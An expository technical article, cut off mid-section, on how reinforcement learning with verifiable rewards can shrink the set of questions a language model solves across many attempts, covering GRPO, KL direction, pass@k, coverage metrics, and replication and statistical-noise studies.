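# Support preservation and empirical-support shrinkage in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

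## What is empirical support, and how can reinforcement learning change it?

A large language model learns most of what it can do by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then train it further, often using reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. This training raises the share of questions that the model gets right on a single attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The earlier model was well behind on one attempt, but it caught up and then solved more questions as the number of attempts per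 question grew.

In statistics, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. A language model's empirical support is the set of questions it solves within a fixed number of attempts. Support preservation means that the model still solves those questions after training, and empirical-support shrinkage means that it no longer solves some of them. Both are measured relative to the base model, which here means the model just before the reinforcement learning stage in question, even if it had already been fine-tuned in other ways.

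### Responses and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete response y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

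π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a fixed question, then, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Most of what follows depends on the success probability s, the total probability of all responses that would pass the check. The probability of an individual response is much less useful. If each token of a 10,000-token solution has a natural log-probability of −0.1, that exact solution has a probability of about e^−1000, and the model will in practice never write it twice. The model's success probability can still be 0.3, because the probabilities of an immense number of differently worded solutions add up.

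### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the learned reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run of this kind, which produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the model writes 16 rollouts, or complete responses, for each of 32 questions. A rule-based program assigns an accuracy reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight goes to responses in the right format. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

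The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Rollout i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Without the format reward, r_i is 0 or 1. If 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only one succeeds, the advantages are +3.87 and −0.26, so a rare success is strongly reinforced when it is sampled. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty (discussed below), as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

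The update changes the network's weights so as to increase

(1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where G is the size of the group and ρ_i is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Successes become more likely and failures less likely. The clipping ends the push once ρ_i has risen past 1 + ε for a success or fallen below 1 − ε for a failure. The ratio is there because the two models drift apart: the DeepSeek run drew 8,192 responses at a time and worked through them in 16 batches, so by the later batches the model had already moved away from the version that wrote them.

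Some implementations compute the ratio token by token, but every token in a response still shares a single advantage, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An unnecessary step in a successful solution therefore gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem, and the sound opening of a failed attempt gets the same blame as its mistake. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising one token's probability also lowers the combined probability of the others. Those others may include a token that would have started a different correct solution that did not appear among the 16 rollouts.

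### The KL penalty and its direction

Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. The objective is then to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ ref)

where R is the reward, E averages over questions and over the model's own responses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (papers write it as β or as 1/β). KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

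KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ]

The penalty is optional and often weak. Guo and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty no longer measured distance from the original reference. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics questions, omits the penalty because the two available graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the model and a reference copy.

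KL divergence is asymmetric, and its direction matters for support. Reverse KL puts the model being trained first, as in the formula above, and averages over that model's responses. Forward KL puts the target first and averages over the target's responses. Suppose a target gives probability 0.5 to each of two solutions, while the model gives 0.999 to one and 0.001 to the other. Reverse KL is then 0.69 and forward KL is 2.76. As the model's probability for the second solution falls towards zero, reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.693, while forward KL grows without limit. Minimising reverse KL therefore allows the model to miss parts of the target that minimising forward KL would penalise it heavily for missing.

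RLVR uses the reverse KL divergence, so the penalty gives little protection to rare solutions. Suppose the correct responses to a hard question hold 1 percent of the reference model's probability, and training moves all of it proportionally onto the other responses. The divergence is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, and at a weight of 0.001 the penalty is only about 0.00001 reward points. The expected reward on the question also drops by 0.01, which is a much larger deterrent, but this drop affects a GRPO update only when at least one rollout on that question succeeds.

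### Exact and empirical support

The exact support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives any probability above zero:

supp(π) = { y : π(y | x) > 0 }

The exact support of a softmax model is of little interest because it contains every finite response both before and after training. The exponential of a finite score is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every position. The probability of a finite response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would eventually spell out a correct solution. Training can, however, visibly change which solutions appear within a practical number of attempts.

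Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, built their measurements on this finite version. A question enters a model's empirical support when at least one of n sampled responses passes the verifier, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

Each question then falls into one of four classes: preservation if both models solve it within the budget, expansion if only the trained model does, shrinkage if only the base model does, and a fourth class if neither does. Wu and colleagues used budgets of up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics, and shrinkage exceeded expansion in every model-level total they report. Even a budget of that size can't show that a model would never solve a particular question, because zero successes in 8,192 independent samples are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a success probability of up to 0.00037.

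Evaluations often alter the softmax probabilities before sampling. Truncation rules, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes them, choose a subset of the vocabulary at each position and set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. For example, *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) defines top-p sampling as keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled with p = 0.95 and a temperature of 0.6, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

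If a model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, temperature scaling changes these to about 91 and 9 percent, and top-p sampling keeps both. If training shifts the original probabilities to 90 and 10 percent, temperature scaling changes them to 97.5 and 2.5 percent, and top-p sampling removes the second continuation. The evaluation can then no longer sample it, even though the model still gives it a 10 percent probability before temperature scaling. The measured value of s therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule.

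### Two questions, many attempts

The usual summary of such measurements is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the m questions of a benchmark:

pass@k = (1/m) Σ_i [ 1 − (1 − s_i)^k ]

Here s_i is the probability that a single sample answers question i correctly, and pass@1 is average accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one question, researchers draw n samples, of which c are correct, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer.

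In a hypothetical benchmark of two questions, the base model succeeds on the first with probability 0.3 and on the second with probability 0.01. After training, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.0001.

| Attempts per question (k) | pass@k, base model | pass@k, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.513 |
| 8,192 | 1.000 | 0.780 |

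Training has nearly tripled accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model is ahead when each model gets eight or more attempts. Both models almost surely solve the first question within a dozen or so attempts, so beyond that the comparison depends on the second question. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule that pass@N depends on the questions whose single-attempt success rate is of order 1/N, and that average pass@1 is a poor guide to it.

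The last row of the table shows that the trained model can still solve the second question, but it needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of doing so, while the base model needs about 300. How the question is classified also depends on chance. In a single comparison with 256 samples from each model, it counts as shrinkage about 90 percent of the time. Neither model solves it about 7 percent of the time, and both do about 2 percent of the time.

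Entropy is a different quantity, which some authors use as a sign of narrowing. It measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x)

Nobody can sum the entropy formula over all possible responses, so Wu and colleagues computed two substitutes from 32 responses per question. Token-level entropy applies the formula to the next-token probabilities and averages over positions. Answer-level entropy applies it to the frequencies of the final answers. The two can move in opposite directions. After long RLVR training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, token-level entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while answer-level entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent.

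Neither number measures support. Answer-level entropy includes wrong answers and unfinished responses, so it also falls when a model stops making scattered mistakes. If training raises the share of correct responses to a question from half to nine tenths, the entropy of the split between correct and incorrect responses drops from 0.69 to 0.33, even though the model may not have lost any solutions.

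### Why coverage matters

In the example, the trained model is the better choice for a user who asks once and takes the first answer. Other settings call for coverage, which is the share of questions a model can solve, or of distinct correct solutions it can find, with many samples.

Lost support matters most plainly for search at test time. When a checker is available after training, as with unit tests for code, a system can draw many responses and keep one that passes. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure how long such a search takes by "response coverage", which is the expected number of attempts to get a first success, 1/s, averaged over questions. Smaller values are better. In the example, response coverage is about 52 for the base model and about 5,000 for the trained one. Without a checker, the base model's advantage shrinks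 or disappears, because somebody still has to pick the one correct response out of hundreds. Yue and colleagues accordingly use pass@k to probe what a model can reach and do not claim that it measures practical usefulness.

Further training also depends on coverage. Huang and colleagues observe that with 0/1 rewards, the estimated gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. On the second question, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 15 percent of the time for the base model and about 0.16 percent of the time for the trained model, so a later round of GRPO would have almost nothing to learn from. Some experimental evidence bears on this point, though it concerns entropy rather than solved questions. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard algorithms lower entropy as they train, and that models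 trained with its entropy-preserving methods could still learn in new environments later.

Some tasks also have several good answers, or several routes to one answer. A model that used to produce two valid proofs and now produces only the first still solves the question, so question-level counts and pass@k record no loss. *FlowRL* (2025) attributes this kind of narrowing to reward maximisation and argues that a model that overfits the dominant solution generalises worse to less frequent valid ones. When exactly one final answer is right, concentrating probability on it is useful, as Wu and colleagues say, and variety is valuable in the routes to that answer.

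### A proposed explanation in two halves

One explanation of the shrinkage has two halves, which concern two kinds of training. Both are claims to be tested.

A reward-maximising update, such as a GRPO step, raises expected reward but does not specify how to divide probability among correct responses. With a reward of 0 or 1, a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that alternates among twenty, so the reward alone neither favours nor penalises narrowing. One partial explanation for shrinkage is that such updates also strengthen wrong reasoning paths that share steps with successful ones. Rewarding a correct solution makes its opening steps more likely, which also raises the probability of faulty continuations of that opening and lowers the probability of correct solutions that begin differently.

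*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) addresses a related problem with rewarding only the final answer. If two rollouts share their first two steps and only one goes wrong at the third, the reward reinforces the shared steps in one rollout and penalizes them in the other. The paper argues that such rewards discard partly correct attempts and sharpen the model too much around the correct solutions it happened to sample. This is evidence that correct and incorrect rollouts share steps, but it doesn't show whether incorrect paths gain probability overall.

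The second half of the claim is that distribution-matching updates, which move the model towards a specified target distribution, can also concentrate probability on fewer solutions. *GFlowRL* (2026) uses a target that gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. Another common target is the exponential tilt of the base distribution, which is that exponential multiplied by the base model's probability for the response, then normalised.

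*FlowRL* proposes distribution matching to counter the narrowing that reward maximisation causes, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a matching term to GRPO for the same purpose. Both methods' target distributions include every correct response that the base model could produce. But a trained model only approximates its target, and an approximation that minimises reverse KL can omit a solution holding 1 percent of the target's probability while increasing the divergence by only about 0.01 nats.

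## How many solvable questions are lost in practice?

Yue and colleagues' April 2025 study, which brought the problem to wide attention, relied mainly on models that other groups had already trained. For mathematics, it used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The open project SimpleRL-Zoo had trained a version of each with GRPO on two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. The study tested each original model and its trained version on six benchmarks, sampling 128 responses per question on most of the larger ones and 1,024 on two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

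The base models overtook the trained ones once the number of attempts per question reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the questions at 128 attempts than its trained version. Two coding models and one model for questions with images showed the same pattern.

For a few pairs of base and trained models, Yue and colleagues also listed which questions each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a subset of about fifty problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a trained coding model lost four of the 23 problems that its base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

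Their own training runs, which used six algorithms to train Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems from Omni-MATH, gave a more mixed result. On 821 held-out problems, the trained models' pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for the base model, and three of the six finished slightly ahead of it. All six finished slightly ahead on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

### Counting gains and losses

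A pass@k curve shows only the net change, so a model that loses ten questions and gains ten others looks unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models question by question. In the October 2026 version of their paper, P, E and S are the numbers of questions classed as preservation, expansion and shrinkage, and O is the number that neither model solves.

The table shows four rates that summarise these counts, calculated for ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning, where P = 2,388, E = 48, S = 175 and O = 793.

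| Rate | Formula | ProRL-1.5B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Support retention rate (SRR) | P / (P + S) | 2,388 / 2,563 = 0.932 |
| New discovery rate (NDR) | E / (P + E) | 48 / 2,436 = 0.020 |
| Support dynamic score (SDS) | 2 × SRR × NDR / (SRR + NDR) | 0.039 |
| Net support change rate (NSCR) | (E − S) / (P + E + S) | −127 / 2,611 = −0.049 |

The trained model still solves 93 percent of the problems its base model solved, and 2 percent of the problems it solves are ones the base model did not. SDS is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so it stays close to the smaller one.

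NDR and SDS also could not have been high here, because the base model had already solved three quarters of the questions. Even if the trained model had kept all of those and solved every remaining question, NDR would be only 0.25. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 5.7 percent of the questions its base model had missed and lost 6.8 percent of those the base model had solved. On the mathematics questions alone, it gained 9 of 136 (6.6 percent) and lost 62 of 1,411 (4.4 percent), so the gain rate was higher than the loss rate. The total number of solved questions still fell because there were far more questions to lose than to gain.

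The excess of losses over gains varied widely among the eight trained models:

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Share of base model's successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.0% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 2.0% |
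| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 3.1% |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 0.5% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.9% |

The larger language models lost less, but the rows also differ in training recipe, base model and sampling budget, which ranges from 256 samples per question for OLMo to up to 8,192 for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. The net change for Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B is seven questions out of nearly 3,000.

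Losses also vary by type of question. ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost only one of the 498 MATH500 questions that its base model had solved. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it lost 26 of 101 and gained three.

Wu and colleagues also tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and found all three kinds of change. On a hard graph-colouring task, where connected points must have different colours, ProRL solves 96 percent of the puzzles in one attempt, while the base model solves 12 percent. With 2,048 attempts, both solve all of them, so training made solutions much easier to find but did not increase the number of puzzles solvable within that many attempts.

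On arc_1d, where the model must infer a rule that transforms a row of digits, ProRL keeps its lead over the base model. With one attempt, ProRL solves 4 percent of the problems and the base model solves 1 percent. With 2,048 attempts, they solve 68 and 57 percent. The base model was still improving at that point, up from 46 percent at 1,024 attempts. ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym puzzles, and the base model often wrote its answers in a format that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction to reduce that disadvantage.

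Shrinkage appears on leg_counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals. With one attempt per question, ProRL solves 28 percent of the questions and the base model solves 4 percent. ProRL reaches 30 percent at two attempts and stays there through 1,024, which suggests that it solves each question either almost every time or almost never. The base model matches ProRL at 128 attempts and reaches 40 percent at 1,024.

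### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the same start

Other kinds of further training do not necessarily reduce coverage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the tokens of solutions from another source, without sampling or reward. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and also with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same dataset of mathematics problems for both. They then drew 256 responses per question on six benchmarks.

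On five of the six benchmarks, which have 1,517 questions in total, supervised fine-tuning gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. More than half of DAPO's losses came from OlympiadBench. On the sixth, AIME 2024, supervised fine-tuning gained as many questions as it lost, and DAPO had a net gain of one.

DAPO usually did better than the supervised model with few attempts. On Minerva, it solved 40.8 percent of the questions with one attempt, compared with 36.0 percent for the supervised model. The supervised model was slightly ahead at 16 attempts, and at 256 it solved 66.9 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for DAPO.

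The two models trained on the same problems but learned from different solutions. Supervised fine-tuning used supplied solutions, which can contain steps the model would rarely write itself, whereas DAPO can reinforce only what the model samples. Yue and colleagues found a similar advantage for distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had higher pass@k than the base model throughout the curve. Part of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and DAPO may therefore come from new material in the solutions rather than the form of the update.

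### How losses build up during training

Coverage tends to fall late in a run, after most of the improvement in accuracy on new questions. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the first 150 steps raised accuracy on the held-out Omni-MATH problems from 10.2 to 25.1 percent and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4 points, to 63.9 percent. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising during those later steps, from 26.1 to 42.5 percent.

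Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0 to 85.5 percent over the first 150 steps and then to 79.7 percent by step 300. Relative to the starting model, the step-30 checkpoint had gained 13 questions and lost 22, while the step-300 checkpoint had gained 5 and lost 61. On Minerva and AIME 2025, some intermediate checkpoints solved more questions than the starting model, but the final ones solved fewer.

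*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the same sequence: the number of newly solved questions peaks early, while lost questions accumulate. So a user who cares about coverage might do better with an earlier checkpoint, even if the final one has the best single-attempt accuracy.

Some problems that a model stops solving late in training remain unsolved even with many more attempts. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a model solved 91 of 150 problems at step 50. By step 275, it had lost 33 of them and gained none. The researchers then sampled up to 2,048 new responses for each lost problem, and none was correct. On a matched set of 33 problems that the model still solved, it solved every problem again within 64 attempts. Format failures may explain part of the loss, because on the lost problems the late checkpoint produced no answer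 that the checker could read.

In the same experiment, the share of known solutions that the model reached on the 58 problems solved by both checkpoints fell from 0.56 to 0.29. All of these losses are relative to step 50, and by one measure the original model was narrower than at either checkpoint. Its correct responses covered 18 percent of the feasible operator classes, which group solutions by the operations they use, compared with 54 percent at step 50 and 25 percent at step 275.

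### Temporal forgetting

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, call it temporal forgetting when a model answers a question correctly at some point in training but incorrectly at the end. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each checkpoint gives one fixed response to each question.

The Lost Score is the percentage of benchmark questions that the base model answers correctly and the fine-tuned model does not. It averaged 9.5 percent across 13 public models, some trained with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning. A model can lose questions and still improve overall. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reinforcement-learning model, raised OlympiadBench accuracy from 48.3 to 53.5 percent while losing 6.4 percent of the questions, so it must have correctly answered another 11.6 percent that the base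 model got wrong.

Li and colleagues also trained three Qwen2.5 models with each method and saved eight checkpoints per run. The Ever Correct Score is the percentage of questions that at least one checkpoint answers correctly, and the Temporal Forgetting Score is that percentage minus the final model's accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, these scores were 58.7 and 19.0 on OlympiadBench. Across models and benchmarks, the Temporal Forgetting Score ranged from 6.4 to 56.1. By this definition, the scores are percentages of all questions, although the paper's abstract describes them as percentages of final errors.

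A wrong greedy response is weak evidence that a question has left empirical support. A small shift in probabilities can change the most probable token early in a solution, and with it the final answer, while barely changing the chance of success over many samples.

Guessing is also a problem on multiple-choice tests. The highest scores came from GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. Random guessing at each of eight checkpoints would produce at least one correct answer on about 90 percent of the questions.

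Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, developed a correction for this. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses uniformly among c options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. If accuracy is a before training and b after it, the expected share of questions that change from right to wrong by chance is

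(1 − a) / (c − 1) × (1 − b)

For DeepScaleR-1.5B on GPQA-Diamond, a is 0.354 and b is 0.369, so chance alone accounts for 13.6 percent of questions. The measured Lost Score was 15.7, so chance does not explain the remaining 2 percent or so.

Harmon and colleagues applied the correction to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. Models trained on reasoning, by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, had large gains over their base models in mathematics and logic. Forgetting was generally low, but it was moderate for general knowledge and large for questions about culture. Harmon and colleagues did not separate the two training methods because the patterns looked alike.

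Repeated sampling gives better evidence for temporal forgetting than greedy decoding. Li and colleagues drew 64 responses per question on AIME 2024, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Using eight checkpoints solved about six more of the 30 questions, a gain of over 19 percentage points.

### Why token entropy can rise while answers converge

Answer-level entropy fell in every comparison that Wu and colleagues made. Token-level entropy rose for ProRL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the earlier entropy example, and for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, but it fell for the AceReason and Skywork models.

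The final answer A is determined by the response Y, so the entropy of the response has two parts:

H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y | A)

H(A) measures how much the final answers vary, and H(Y | A) measures how much responses with the same answer vary. Training can reduce H(A) and increase H(Y | A). If a model always answers 12 but has ten equally likely responses that reach it, its response entropy is log 10, or about 2.30, and its answer entropy is zero. If it instead gives four answers equally often, each with a single fixed response, both entropies are log 4, or about 1.39.

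Response length matters too, because token-level entropy is an average over positions. ProRL's token entropy rose, but its responses shrank from an average of 10,422 tokens to 6,479. Multiplying token entropy by length on each benchmark gives a rough estimate of the entropy of the whole response, and the average of these estimates fell by about 27 percent. The 32-billion-parameter DAPO model's responses grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens, and the same estimate rose nearly fivefold while its answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61.

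Raising the sampling temperature does not fully recover the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at large k. They concluded that lower entropy contributes to the loss of coverage but does not fully explain it.

### Replications in 2026

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested four trained models on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training set. Each model wrote 128 responses per problem, of up to 32,768 tokens each. The gains in this table are calculated from the losses and net changes Yang reports.

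| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

Net shrinkage therefore appears again in the two smaller models but not clearly in the two larger ones. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained more problems than it lost, whereas Wu and colleagues counted five gains and nine losses for it on their mathematics benchmarks.

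Yang also used 1,000 problems to retest the SimpleRL-Zoo models from Yue and colleagues' study. With 128 attempts per problem, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions scored 1.7 and 2.1 points below their base models, but neither deficit was distinguishable from sampling noise in Yang's test. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest models developers train this way.

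The results of a controlled experiment agree with the earlier comparison of supervised fine-tuning and DAPO. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, then tested all five models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 samples per problem. Each GRPO model fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096. The supervised model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096. The GRPO deficits are about half a percent of the problems, which suggests a small loss of coverage.

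The questions most likely to be lost are those the base model seldom solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times from different random seeds and found that the losses fell on "boundary" questions. The base model solves these in less than 10 percent of single attempts but has more than a 40 percent chance of solving them at least once in 256, so its success probability per attempt is between about 0.2 and 10 percent. Some of this concentration is expected from arithmetic alone, because if the success probability on a question fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the model would still have a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

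Difficulty alone does not determine which questions a model loses, however. Yang describes two AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems that the two 1.5-billion-parameter models lost, more than 99 percent of responses ended normally with a readable answer. A single wrong answer made up 51 to 58 percent of them, so training can reduce answer entropy by concentrating probability on a mistake.

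The results for agents, which act over several steps and use tools, are more favourable to reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool, trained it with GRPO on 200 questions, and tested it on 100 "bridge" questions, which require a second search based on the result of the first. With 64 attempts of up to five search rounds each, the trained agent gained five questions and lost one. It also gained five and lost one on 100 questions that needed two independent searches. On 100 mathematics problems without the tool, it gained three and lost three.

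These counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as the combined ten to two would occur about 4 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions had the opposite effect from the one in mathematics, as the fine-tuned agent gained three bridge questions and lost seven.

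## Are the measured losses real?

A single accidental success by the base model can be enough to produce a recorded loss, and critics have proposed several ways such losses could appear without any real change in what the model can solve.

### Chance

If a model fails a question n times in a row, the highest success probability compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is the solution of (1 − s)^n = 0.05:

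s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This formula gives the earlier figure of 0.00037 for 8,192 samples. The bound is looser with fewer samples, at 0.0015 for 2,048 and 0.0116 for 256.

Rare successes can also make identical models look different. If a model has a 1/8,192 chance of solving a question on each sample, it will solve the question at least once in 8,192 samples about 63 percent of the time. If two copies of that model were compared, only one would solve the question in 46.5 percent of comparisons (2 × 0.632 × 0.368). Half of these differences would look like shrinkage and half like expansion, so the noise inflates both counts equally.

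A sign test uses this symmetry to calculate the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each question that changed class, would split at least as unevenly as the gains and losses did. That probability is below 10⁻¹⁶ for the 48 gains and 175 losses of ProRL-1.5B-v2, and 34 percent for the 16 gains and 23 losses of Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B. If all 48 of ProRL-1.5B-v2's gains were noise, roughly 48 of its losses would be too, leaving about 127 losses that noise doesn't explain.

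Of the eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, five show net shrinkage that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level: both ProRL versions, both AceReason models and Skywork-OR1-7B. Net shrinkage is not significant for Phi4, OLMo (83 gains against 104 losses, p = 0.14) or the image model. The five results are not fully independent, because the two ProRL versions share a base model, as do AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B. If a base model solved some problems by luck, both models trained from it would show extra losses.

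The sign test does not assess individual questions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* provides a test that does, based on 256 samples from each model. If the two models were equally good at a question and had c successes between them, the chance that all c came from the base model would be C(256, c)/C(512, c), or roughly 1/2^c. One base success is therefore weak evidence of a loss, while five give a probability of 0.0306. Of the questions lost in that experiment, 91 had at least two base successes and 32 had at least five. A few of the 32 could still be due to chance, since a large benchmark has many questions on which an uneven split could occur.

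Pass@k curves need a similar precaution, because the base model may lead by luck at one of the many values of k. Yang therefore computed confidence bands for the whole difference between two curves. Using these bands, Yang confirmed a crossover for the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but not for the two 7-billion-parameter models. Chance alone therefore can't explain the finding, though the evidence is strongest for small models.

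### Lucky guesses

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as correct. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and uniform guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Guessing would produce apparent shrinkage if the base model's guesses were more varied than the trained model's, and so more likely to include the right number. That is plausible because training concentrates a model's answers, sometimes on a single mistake.

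*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k is misleading for this reason and proposes Cover@τ, the share of questions for which at least a proportion τ of the responses are correct. In the earlier two-question example, the base model's success probabilities were 0.3 and 0.01, and the trained model's were 0.9 and 0.0001. At τ = 0.005, the base model covers both questions and the trained model covers only the first. At τ = 0.5, the trained model still covers the first, but the base model covers neither. A high threshold excludes both lucky guesses and sound solutions that appear rarely, so Cover@τ cannot show which of the two the base model's extra successes were.

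Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning as well as the final answer in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response as a success only if its final answer is right and a judge model approves its chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer.

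The judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gives three verdicts on each solution. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

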